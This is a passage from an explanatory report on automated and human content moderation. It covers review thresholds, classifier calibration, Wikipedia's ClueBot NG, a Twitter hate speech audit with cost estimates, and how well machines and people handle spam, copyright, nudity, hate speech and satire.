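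When a post arrives, their alternative estimates the expected loss if software decides alone, added up over the time the post would attract viewers. It sends the post to human review only if that loss is larger than the delay the post would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. A version that also has to learn how harmful each type of post is reserves one place in the queue for a post reviewed mainly to improve its estimates of harm.

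Lykouris and Weng prove that with software alone, or people alone, the avoidable loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant, while under their method it grows at most with the square root of that time. If posts attract viewers for four times as long, the loss with software or people alone can quadruple, while the upper limit under their method only doubles. The proof assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, and the method was tested in simulations. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* also accounts for losses from waiting in the decision to involve an expert.

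### Confident where people disagree

All these methods need a way to identify doubtful posts. Many systems use the model's own confidence, but a model can assign high confidence to a post that divides human readers. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested how often this happens, using 142,658 public comments, each rated by several people. Disagreement was highest when half the raters called a comment toxic. Yadav deliberately included many contested comments because most ordinary comments are plainly harmless.

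Yadav tested an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities rather than text. It costs $0.000025 per comment, cheap enough for a platform to check every post. Yadav asked it ten yes/no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six covered narrower categories such as threats and insults, and three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

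The model's uncertainty about toxicity had almost no relation to human disagreement (correlation −0.04). When used to pick out the quarter of comments that divided raters most, it scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One sarcastic comment thanked someone for demonstrating the "lack of a functioning brain". The model gave it a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. Another comment got the same 96%, although only 30% of raters called it toxic. Under the example thresholds, software would remove both without human review.

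Some of this comes from the overconfidence described earlier. In a random sample of ordinary comments, only 49% of raters, on average, judged a comment toxic when the model had scored it at 0.97. Recalibration halved the average error on such comments.

Yadav found a better signal of disagreement in the answers to the six narrower questions. If the model was undecided on several of them, people were likely to disagree about the comment. This measure scored 0.75, but only 0.52 on a second dataset, about hate speech. The questions about sarcasm and coded language didn't help.

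Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had more success with 1,000 comments from the same hate speech collection. They gave one language model five different instructions, for instance to focus on harm, free expression or the law, and compared the five verdicts and the reasons given. Comments that drew similar reasons but different verdicts were good candidates for human review. This method scored 0.72 at finding the comments that divided people most, compared with 0.61 for a single model's stated confidence. It requires five model calls per comment, so it probably suits a second look better than a first pass over everything.

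Neither result applies to every model. Yadav found that the confidence of specialised toxicity classifiers, such as Google's Perspective, tracked human disagreement fairly well, although Perspective and some of the others had been trained on the same comments. Yadav also tested only one version of one product. Raters may disagree because some were careless, as well as because a case is hard.

Yadav also examined whether a platform should send contested posts to review, and found that this depends on how it weighs errors and reviews. Yadav gave a wrongful removal a weight of 1, a missed violation 5 and a review 0.5. With these weights, the formulas above give a review band from 0.10 to 0.50. A comment on which raters split evenly lies at the upper edge, where a review has no net benefit. Selecting comments for review by human disagreement was therefore little better than choosing at random,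 while selecting them by the model's raw confidence had a larger benefit.

The advantage of raw confidence was a coincidence. After correction, a raw score of 0.5 meant a probability of about 0.24, which is near 0.17, the point at which leaving a comment up and removing it had the same expected loss under Yadav's numbers. Automatic decisions have the highest expected loss for comments near that point. If the losses assigned to errors were different or the model were recalibrated, the match could disappear. Yadav recommends calibrating the scores and then reviewing the comments for which an automatic decision has the highest expected loss, calculated as the smaller of *bp* and *a*(1 − *p*).

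Yadav tried 15 combinations of costs, and raw confidence beat the measure of disagreement in 12 of them. But all 15 made a missed violation at least twice as costly as a wrongful removal. With the costs from the start of this section, where wrongful removal is worse, an evenly contested post is well inside the band and reviewing it saves 2.0. A platform that strongly wants to avoid wrongful removals therefore has a reason to send satire and reclaimed slurs to human reviewers, but it may not find those posts by looking for low confidence.

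### Fixing the error rate first

Some communities set the line by deciding how many wrongful removals they will accept, rather than by assigning a weight to each type of error. Wikipedia's volunteers did this in 2010 with ClueBot NG, a program that scores edits with a neural network and reverts those that look like vandalism. The operators chose the share of good edits that the bot could wrongly revert, found the score threshold that met this limit on a sample of human-checked edits, and accepted whatever share of vandalism the bot then caught.

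In the debate on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the operators soon lowered the limit from 0.5% to 0.25%, after other editors preferred the lower figure. They reported that the bot still caught over half of all vandalism at that level. One operator called this a good trade because it freed volunteers to write articles.

Another editor, Stepheng3, objected that the 0.25% rate sounded better than it was. If 10% of edits are vandalism and the bot catches 60% of it, then for every 10,000 edits it makes 600 correct reverts and about 22 wrongful ones. At that rate, 1 in 28 reverts is wrong, or about 90 of the 2,500 made each day. Most of the affected editors were newcomers, and Stepheng3 feared that someone whose first contribution was reverted within seconds would not come back. The operators replied that nobody had shown that such users leave.

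On 29 November 2010, after a critic had suggested a false positive rate of 0.1%, the operators raised the threshold until the bot made no mistakes on the 963 good edits in their test sample. They took this to mean a rate of about 0.1%, but the sample was too small to establish that, because a bot with a true rate of 0.25% would also pass this test about one time in eleven. The operators admitted they needed more data. They could not measure the new catch rate exactly either, but estimated that the bot was still more than five times as effective as its predecessor, which had caught about 5% of vandalism.

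A limit like this avoids an argument about prices, but it still implies one. Suppose the stricter threshold reduced the catch rate from 60% to 40%. For every 10,000 edits, it would spare about 13 or 14 good ones and let through 200 more acts of vandalism. Anyone who prefers the stricter limit on those numbers values one wrongful revert at about 15 missed acts of vandalism or more. (What happened when the bot was offline comes up later.)

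A wrongful revert also does less harm when the user can easily undo it. ClueBot NG normally did not revert the same person on the same article twice in one day, so anyone it had wrongly reverted could make the edit again. But one newcomer wrote that the warning had not made this clear, and that they gave up on reporting the error because the process looked so daunting. Clearer instructions would have lowered *a* without any change to the threshold. Another critic suggested using the network's scores only to help volunteers find likely vandalism. If a person had confirmed each revert, the bot could safely have flagged many more edits.

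### Who sets the costs

Someone has to judge how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation, because no amount of data on posts can settle the question. The answer depends on whose losses they count. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the revenue lost when customers leave because of mistakes nobody caught. By that measure, a wrongful removal that drives no customer away costs nothing, however much it harms the person who posted. Meta's ranking formula relies on a severity scale that the company draws up itself.

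Companies reveal something about these values through their thresholds, even if they never write the costs down. If a review costs 0.5 and software removes posts above 0.95, the platform is acting as if a wrongful removal costs 10. If it raises the threshold to 0.99, it is acting as if the cost were 50. When Zuckerberg announced in 2025 that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence, he was in effect raising *a* relative to *h* across the platform. Users can't do this calculation unless they know the thresholds and the cost of a review, and it works only if the scores are calibrated.

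A later section covers the principles proposed for valuing the two errors, but who gets to apply them is a separate question. Wikipedia's editors could read the arguments, propose a different limit and see the operators adopt it within days. Even there, experienced editors did most of the arguing, while most of the wrongful reverts affected people with fewer than ten edits.

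## Does the scale of a large platform force full automation?

The usual argument for full automation is that no company could hire enough reviewers. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) says that people post billions of pieces of content a day on Facebook and Instagram, too many for even thousands of reviewers to get through. YouTube users upload more than 20 million videos and write more than 100 million comments a day, according to Tubefilter (2025).

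Rough arithmetic supports the premise that large platforms carry too much content for people to review it all. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the output of Facebook and Instagram at "hundreds of billions" of items a quarter. At 300 billion, that would be about 3.3 billion a day. A moderator can review perhaps 600 to 800 items a day, so reading everything once would take at least 4 million moderators a day. At $20 an hour, close to the minimum Facebook set for its US contract moderators in 2019, their wages would come to about $240 billion a year. Many moderators earn far less, but even at a tenth of that wage the total would be $24 billion. YouTube would need about 42,000 people just to watch the first minute of every new video.

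That doesn't mean software has to make the decisions. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it removed less than 1% of what people posted. On the same assumption of 300 billion items, that is at most 33 million removals a day, and about 41,000 moderators could check every one before it took effect. Meta would need far more than the roughly 15,000 reviewers it had in 2021, and checking removals wouldn't catch violations the software missed. But it would cost a hundredth as much as reading everything, and Meta could skip checking obvious spam.

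A small share of videos also gets most of the viewing. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) cites a finding by the firm Omdia that the least-watched 99% of YouTube's videos account for only 9% of viewing time. YouTube cannot know at upload which videos will be in the most-watched 1%, but it could have a person review a video once its audience starts to grow.

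### Is size a choice?

Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar at Microsoft Research and Cornell University, argues in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020) that companies present the enormous size of their platforms as inevitable, when it results from business choices. Treating automation as the only answer to that size therefore takes for granted the growth that a critic would dispute. Gillespie adds that it isn't clear that software should moderate, even if it could do so effectively.

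In an earlier essay in the magazine Logic, Gillespie writes that this growth requires the public to tolerate that even child sexual abuse material is sometimes available on its favourite platforms. *The Fact of Content Moderation* (Gillespie, 2023) extends the criticism to researchers. Those who try to solve the platforms' problems on the platforms' terms tend to overlook solutions that threaten the business model, and they come to accept that social media must exist in its present form. Gillespie, a Microsoft employee, acknowledges that this criticism is odd coming from someone in that position.

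Gillespie is right that nothing forces a company to be this large, but smaller platforms might not need less software. If a thousand companies shared Meta's 3.3 billion daily posts, reading them all would still take 4 million people. The need for software depends on how many posts there are for each moderator a platform can afford. That number falls only if people post less, the platform spends more per post, or users do some of the moderation, as Wikipedia's volunteers do. Gillespie's objection seems stronger against a company that expands into a new language before it has anyone who can moderate in it, since the company could have hired moderators first.

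### What Twitter left online

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail how much human reviewers can achieve against hate speech on a huge platform if software only chooses what they read. The study starts from all 375 million public tweets and retweets that users posted on Twitter (now X) during 24 hours in September 2022. Another team had collected them, each about ten minutes after it was posted.

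The researchers drew 30,000 of the original tweets at random in each of eight languages, then another 15,000 per language in a draw weighted towards tweets with many early likes, replies and shares. They repeated both draws for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, for a total of 540,000 tweets. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, and the majority verdict counted. In February 2023, five months after posting, the researchers checked which tweets were still available.

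On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day would see one about every two days. After five months, only about 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and that includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind just under 9% of the hateful tweets. Explicit calls for violence disappeared no more often (12 of 60). Tweets that all three annotators called hateful also disappeared about as often as those that only one did, so Twitter was probably not leaving up only the debatable cases.

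Scams (56%) and adult content (50%) disappeared much more often. After adjustment for language and for features of the tweet and the account, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hateful tweets was close to zero.

The contrast between scams and hate is fairly solid, since it also appears in the four country samples, where 38% of scams and 15% of hateful tweets disappeared. The contrast between adult content and hate is much weaker than the average suggests. It comes mostly from Turkish and Arabic, where 72% and 59% of adult tweets disappeared. In the other six languages together, 24% of adult tweets and 19% of hateful tweets disappeared, and in the country samples adult content disappeared no more often than hate did.

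Twitter acted against scams on the same platform, so volume alone does not explain why so much hate stayed up. Scams may be easier for software to detect. Nearly all the scams that disappeared did so because Twitter had suspended the account, and software may be able to identify a spam account by its behaviour, regardless of the text. But when the researchers adjusted for bot-like and other account features, these explained only about a quarter of the gap between scams and hate. They conclude that Twitter chose to spend its resources elsewhere, which is plausible, but an outside audit cannot show what the company intended.

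### A poor judge can be a good sorter

Tonneau and colleagues next tested whether software could have moderated the hate by itself. They ran widely used open-source classifiers and Google's Perspective on the annotated tweets, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for a yes-or-no verdict. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and neither did GPT-5.1.

Many of the highest-scoring mistakes resembled hate speech. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores were crude or aggressive but did not target a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. Even very explicit phrases can mislead software. When the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases such as "kill all jews", only 5 of the 90 matches were violent hate.

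Yet half of the hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2%. In a million tweets, of which 2,900 are hateful, that 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, including 1,450 of the hateful ones.

- If software removes all 32,000, it wrongly removes 30,550 tweets. Its precision is 4.5%, which would be a disaster as a removal policy.
- If moderators read the 32,000, they find one hateful tweet for every 22 they read. If they picked tweets at random, they would find one in 345.

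The same scores are useless for removing tweets automatically but make each moderator almost 16 times as productive. Automatic removal requires separating hate from tweets that closely resemble it, such as an insult or an angry quotation. Sorting tweets for review only requires ranking both above the many ordinary tweets, and a moderator can then tell them apart. Errors in sorting also do much less harm, because a harmless tweet that lands in the queue takes up a moderator's time but stays online.

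The quality of the sorting differed greatly by language. The last column below shows *average precision*, which is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet, going down the list from the highest score. A perfect ranking has an average precision of 1, and a random one has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful tweets.

| Language | Hateful share of tweets | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Average precision of the best classifier |
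|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 9% | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 16% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 22% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 23% | 0.02 |

The English score of 0.11 is low, but it is nearly 60 times what a random order would achieve. In Turkish, the best classifier was only about four times better than chance, so moderators would have to read far more tweets to find the same share of the hateful ones. The removal rates are weaker evidence of differences between languages, because each is based on between 32 and 181 hateful tweets.

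### What the reviewers would cost

Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of sorting to find out how much hate people could stop with it. In the simulation, three moderators review each tweet, and each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. At $20 an hour per moderator, reviewing one tweet costs 60 cents. In the example above, finding one hateful tweet would cost about $13 with sorting and $207 without it.

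The simulation ranks tweets by the classifier's score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of early interactions, so that moderators first see tweets that are popular and probably hateful. This helps because attention is uneven. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no interactions in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all interactions with hateful tweets.

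The formula also puts a tweet without early interactions at the bottom of the queue, however hateful it is, because the logarithm of one is zero. A threatening reply that only its victim reads would wait there. Meta's ranking formula avoids this by adding a constant to the predicted number of views.

The researchers used the number of moderators per language that X reported in 2023 and assumed that these moderators spent 31% of their effort on hate speech, the share of X's manual decisions that concerned hate in 2024. These moderators would prevent an average of 24.5% of interactions with hateful tweets in the six languages for which X gave numbers. The benefit was meaningful in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, which also had few moderators relative to how much people post.

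Preventing 80% would take more people. The table compares the estimated yearly wages with the largest fine that each law allows. Revenue means Twitter's worldwide revenue in 2021, $5.08 billion.

| Tweets covered, worldwide | Yearly cost of preventing 80% | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of revenue (about $66 million) | 10% of revenue (UK Online Safety Act) |
| German | about $21 million | €50 million, then about $52.5 million (Germany's NetzDG) |
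| French and German | 0.8% of revenue | 6% of revenue (DSA) |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue (about $400 million) | 10% in the UK, 6% in the EU |

By the same arithmetic, having three people read every English tweet would cost about $11 billion a year, more than twice Twitter's revenue. With sorting, they would read about 0.6% of those tweets. This is a strong argument against the claim that human review is impossible at this scale, at least for short texts in English.

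Human review is much less affordable across all eight languages because the classifiers sort Arabic and Turkish tweets so badly, even though the simulation assumes lower wages for moderators in those languages. British and EU law does not require a company to moderate Arabic and Turkish tweets worldwide, so a company that spends only where it risks a large fine would leave these users with the least protection. Better classifiers for Arabic and Turkish would make human review cheaper in those languages, so automated sorting can support human review as well as replace it.

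Comparing the cost of moderators with the maximum fine also overstates the financial case for hiring them, because a company pays moderators every year but pays a fine only if a regulator imposes one. Spending $66 million a year to avoid a possible $508 million fine makes financial sense only if it lowers the yearly chance of that fine by at least 13 percentage points. Under NetzDG, the German law that required platforms to remove illegal content until the DSA largely replaced it, the authorities fined Facebook €2 million and Telegram about €5 million, both for procedural failures. Each fine was well below the estimated $21 million a year for German-language moderation. The European Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was larger but was for a lack of transparency. By these estimates, a platform could afford the moderators, but hiring them would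 not necessarily be its cheapest option.

### How far the result carries

Some of the assumptions make the costs look too high. With one moderator per tweet instead of three, the English cost falls to 0.4% of revenue and the German cost to $7 million. Other assumptions make human review look too cheap or too effective. The costs include wages but not management, training or equipment, and the simulation assumes moderators stop every hateful tweet they review. The trained annotators in the audit agreed only moderately with each other, so real moderators would probably let some hateful tweets through and remove some harmless ones.

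The speed of review affects the cost even more. The simulation covers only text, and tweets are short. If moderators could handle only 10 items an hour, as might happen with videos of a few minutes each, the cost of moderating English content would rise to 13% of revenue, more than the maximum British fine. Sorting might also work better or worse for video. The result is therefore weak evidence about TikTok or YouTube, which would need a separate estimate.

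The simulation's measure of success is also a problem. It uses the interactions from a tweet's first ten minutes to decide what moderators should read, then counts those same interactions as prevented, even though they happened before the tweet entered the queue. The estimate makes sense only as a stand-in for later interactions, assuming that tweets that are popular early stay popular. That is often true, but some tweets become popular only hours later, and people can see a tweet without interacting with it.

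The simulation also assumes that moderators act promptly. If they take a day, much of a tweet's audience has already seen it, and the same staff prevent much less harm. A single day of data also cannot show what happens after a terrorist attack or during an election, when hateful posts may multiply within hours. A workforce just large enough for an ordinary day would then fall behind.

Twitter in 2022 differs from today's platforms too. The company changed hands about a month after the tweets were posted, and the staffing figures come from after the new owner's job cuts. Reinstated accounts don't explain the low removal rate, since none of the hateful tweets came from an account on the researchers' list of reversed suspensions. But X's revenue, workforce and mix of content have changed, so the percentages can't be used as a budget for X now, though they are a guide to what was possible then.

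The finding about what software can do alone is the most likely to become outdated. Tonneau and colleagues tested one large language model, GPT-5.1, with one short prompt and no worked examples. The prompt's definition of hate included even "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators followed a policy about direct attacks and incitement to violence. Some of the model's apparent false alarms may therefore have come from the wording of the prompt. A newer model with Twitter's full policy and some difficult examples might do considerably better. But hate is about as rare as the violations in the earlier example of a million posts, so even a much better model could not safely remove tweets on its own unless it flagged almost no harmless ones.

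Language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review in 2025, and the company plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and points to tests in which its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people. Either way, scale did not force the change, because people were already reviewing those posts on a platform of the same size.

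## Which kinds of content can a machine decide, and where do machines and people err?

A platform that can pay people to make only some of its decisions has to choose which ones. Software is most reliable when the file alone is enough to tell whether a post breaks the rule. A known image of child abuse breaks the rule no matter who posts it or why, but the same racist sentence may be an attack or part of a news report about the attack.

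Three other factors affect how well content suits full automation. When a rule rarely changes, past decisions stay useful as training data. When harm spreads within minutes, a missed violation does more harm with every hour it waits in a review queue. When a user can easily reverse a mistake, a wrongful removal does less harm. The table rates the main types of content on all four factors and lists them roughly from most to least suited to full automation.

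| Content | Does the file settle it? | Is the rule stable? | How fast does harm spread? | Can an error be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | Often, together with the account's behaviour | Yes, but tactics change | Fast | Usually |
| Known child abuse files | Yes | Very | Every copy does harm | With difficulty, as the accusation is so grave |
| Known terrorist files | Mostly, but news reports use the same footage | Fairly | Very fast | Only partly, as news goes stale |
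| Copyrighted music | It identifies the song, not the permission | Yes, but it differs by country | Slowly | Mostly, as money can be repaid |
| Nudity | Usually, apart from medical and artistic exceptions | Fairly | Fast if the person did not consent | Partly |
| Hate speech and harassment | Often not | Less so, as slang changes | Sometimes fast | Partly |
| Satire, quotation, news, counter-speech | No | The exceptions call for judgement | The main harm is wrongful removal | Poorly, once the moment has passed |

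These ratings are rough and can conflict. Footage of a terrorist attack spreads so quickly that waiting for a person to review it does real damage, yet journalists have good reasons to show some of it.

### Spam and known files

Spam filters mainly use links, formatting and account behaviour, and rely much less on what a message means. On Twitter, scams disappeared far more often than hate speech. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers enforce the rules with the help of bots. Moderators seldom disputed decisions about spam or about formatting, such as a minimum comment length, even though many of the spam decisions were based on simple keyword rules. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because moderators can't dispute removals they never review.

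Spam filters can also fail because of how people use them. The moderators of one Reddit community sent every comment to the spam filter by default because they feared that Reddit's staff would otherwise step in. As a result, the filter held back harmless comments along with the spam.

Platforms use hash matching to detect known child abuse and terrorist files, but it can miss edited copies, as it did with the Christchurch video. A wrong entry in the database can also cause it to remove content that should stay up, as happened with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A human reviewer at Meta mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and software then removed copies of it across the platform. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

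The matching worked, since the images it removed were copies of the cartoon. If moderators had judged each copy separately, some would have made the same mistake, but probably not all of them. The Board argued that such a high success rate on appeal should have led Meta to carry out a review, and even a crude rule that suspends an entry after ten successful appeals would have triggered one early. The 98% covers a single image, so it does not show how often such banks are wrong.

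Even when a machine correctly matches a post to known terrorist material, that may not settle whether the post should be removed. Meta removed a video of hostages Hamas kidnapped from Israel on October 7, 2023, and restored it with a warning screen only after the Oversight Board took an interest. The post drew attention to human rights abuses, a purpose that would not make an image of child abuse acceptable.

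### Copyright: the right song and the wrong claim

YouTube's Content ID compares every upload with reference files from rights holders. If it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks it or gives its advertising revenue to the rights holder, depending on what the rights holder chose in advance. Rights holders take the revenue in over 90% of cases.

In 2025, Content ID handled 2.5 billion claims, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.4% of those disputes. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rights holder has to sue, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

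Multiplying the two percentages gives 8.7 million reversed claims, or about 0.35% of the total. This is a poor estimate of the error rate. Many uploaders have little reason to dispute a claim, because the video stays up and they may not have been earning anything from it. But an uploader also wins if the rights holder doesn't reply within 30 days. In a study of 29 claims, rights holders dropped 8, and the other 21 expired.

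An outside test gives a different picture. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft, uploaded thousands of private videos with a blank screen and music whose legal status they knew. Two of their samples show how well Content ID finds music and how well it establishes rights:

- Of 4,000 clips from commercial recordings under copyright, Content ID flagged 2,186. It named the right work in 97.9% of these.
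- Of 790 recordings of old classical pieces, none should have received a claim under YouTube's own policy, because the compositions are out of copyright and the performers had released the recordings under free licences. Content ID flagged 359 of them, or 45%.

In the classical sample, the claims usually named the right composition but always the wrong recording. For example, the system could mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for someone else's 2010 recording. It is very good at recognising music, but a match doesn't establish that the claimant owns the performance. YouTube also doesn't require rights holders to enter the date when a copyright expires, so an outdated claim can stay in the database until somebody disputes it. Copyright protection can also depend on where the viewer is. Shostakovich's first symphony is free to use in the United States but protected in the EU until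 2045, and Arnórsson and colleagues found that the system did not reliably handle such differences.

The 45% is the share of wrong claims within a small and unusually difficult group of recordings. Most music on YouTube probably isn't like that, so the figure doesn't show that nearly half of all claims are wrong. Not all of the 1,814 protected clips that Content ID did not flag are technical failures, because many smaller labels have no access to the system or choose not to use it. Content ID flagged about 90% of works from major labels but only about half of the others.

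In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13% of the copyright claims that people filed by hand and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. This doesn't prove that people are less accurate, because they may be handling harder cases.

### Nudity and its exceptions

Meta's software correctly detected nudity in the breast cancer picture on Instagram but did not apply the written exception for medical posts. There were plenty of clues that the post was medical. The picture was pink, matching a campaign popular in Brazil every October, and words such as "ripples" and "wounds" described the symptoms in each photograph.

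A better nudity detector would not have prevented this mistake, because it would have scored the picture even further above the threshold for automatic removal. Meta's later fix was instead to detect signs that the exception applied.

Large language models can read a rule together with its exceptions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both text and images on 4,000 posts from Bluesky. When the prompt contained only short definitions of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised the *F1 score* by up to 25%. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

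Even then, the models sometimes classified the same nudity differently. Google's Gemma 4 labelled some posts merely sexual that another model, Qwen 3.5, labelled pornographic. Two of the researchers compared the labels and preferred Gemma's in 89% of these cases. They preferred Gemma's in only 62% of the cases where it labelled a post sexual art and Qwen labelled it pornographic.

### Hate speech and harassment

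When moderating hateful language, simple filters make mistakes that a person reading the comment would see at once. On Reddit, a filter for racist words removed a comment by someone who jokingly called themselves a "europoor", meaning a poor European. Another filter, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, searched for "tren" and matched "entrenched".

Users can also express hatred without using any word on a list. One Facebook post in Polish showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. The user described themselves as transphobic in their profile. Meta left the post up, but the Oversight Board overruled that decision and found that the company's automated systems had missed the reference to suicide.

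Statistical classifiers do better than word lists, but they confuse hate with mere crudeness, as the Twitter audit showed. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, review earlier tests in which classifiers also relied too heavily on the names of social groups. (Such errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others, which a later section covers.)

Whether a message is harassment often depends on what came before it. "You again?" may be a joke between friends or the fiftieth message from a stalker. A moderator who sees the whole thread can often tell which it is, but in many tests, both models and human annotators see only a single post.

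### Satire, quotation, news and counter-speech

Software has the hardest time with posts that contain forbidden content for a permitted reason. Someone may repeat a slur to condemn it, or mock a racist by imitating them. Counter-speech, which answers hate speech, often quotes it, and classifiers struggled with counter-speech in the tests that Mazzoni and Failla review.

Users often say that moderation misread their intent. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. About eight in ten of the users chose an option to explain what they had meant. Of these, one in three (roughly 1.9 million) said it was a joke, and one in five (roughly 1.1 million) said they wanted to raise awareness. Some users surely gave a false excuse, so these numbers are not a count of errors, but they show how many appeals depend on intent, which the software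 can only guess from the post.

Models can also wrongly flag news. Majumdar and colleagues included 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and charities, and their annotators found none of them harmful. Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to check conversations with chatbots, flagged 15% of them when it used its own list of harms. The strongest general-purpose models flagged none when given Bluesky's full policy. This suggests that language models can avoid the most obvious mistakes with news, but these were mostly ordinary posts. War footage or quoted hate speech would be a much harder test.

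### How often people disagree

Human moderators often make errors too. A moderator who reviews 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift has 36 to 48 seconds for each, even without breaks. Majumdar and colleagues count about 26,000 words in Meta's moderation policy, which takes nearly two hours to read. Moderators therefore work largely from memory, whereas a language model can process the full policy for every post. Gemma 4 processed 49 posts with images per minute when its prompt included all of Bluesky's policy, which is much shorter than Meta's.

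For the Reddit study, Alipour and colleagues collected 4.3 million approvals and removals from the five years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases but only 5% of the undisputed ones.

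Some of these disputes are people correcting bots rather than disagreeing with each other. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the content 95% of the time, and a person usually restored it next. The share of such disputes is unclear because two of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Only 46% of the disputed actions belong to cases that involved a bot, yet 87% of the disputes reportedly began with a bot and ended with a person.

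If two moderators judged every post, their rate of disagreement could be higher or lower than 13.5%. It could be higher because disagreement stays hidden when only one moderator sees a post, or lower because moderators are more likely to reopen decisions that look wrong. The 24 communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects, so other parts of Reddit may have fewer disputes.

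When one moderator overruled another, the one who overruled had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting beginners. That may be part of the explanation, but 51 days is a small difference among volunteers who often serve for years, and the more senior moderator may also simply be the one who gets to make the final decision.

Alipour and colleagues then used six language models to approve or remove 24,000 of the comments. They gave the models the comment and a description of the community and its rules, but not the surrounding conversation. They treated the last action in the log as the correct answer and averaged the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove". Random guessing scores about 0.5 or slightly less on this measure.

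| Type of case | Lowest and highest score among the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only people involved | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot involved | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, only people involved | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot involved | 0.38–0.51 |

The models did no better than chance on cases where people had disagreed. Alipour and colleagues conclude that more capable models may not solve the problem, because the cases themselves are hard, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The models did just as badly on undisputed cases that involved a bot, perhaps because bots often act on things that the text doesn't show, such as the age of an account. Even the best score, 0.61, is poor. Newer models that can read the whole conversation might do considerably better, at least where missing context was the problem.

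### Comparing models with moderators

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was to find content that advertisers may not want to appear next to, which is related to, but different from, enforcing a platform's rules. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that sells this kind of screening to advertisers. The table gives the F1 scores for each type of content and the total cost.

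| Reviewer | Drugs, alcohol, tobacco | Death, injury, war | Children's content | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.93 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | $459 |

People were more accurate in every category, but they cost about 65 cents per video, compared with 2 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Based on the precision and recall figures, the model made about 156 mistakes and people made about 38, so using people cost roughly $8 for each mistake avoided. That would be well worth paying if the mistake would take away someone's livelihood, but not if it would only put a beer advert next to the wrong video.

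The comparison probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy relative to the models. The answers treated as correct came from the reviewers themselves, with corrections by senior staff who checked a sample. If a reviewer made a mistake that nobody checked, it counted as correct, and a model that disagreed was marked wrong. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

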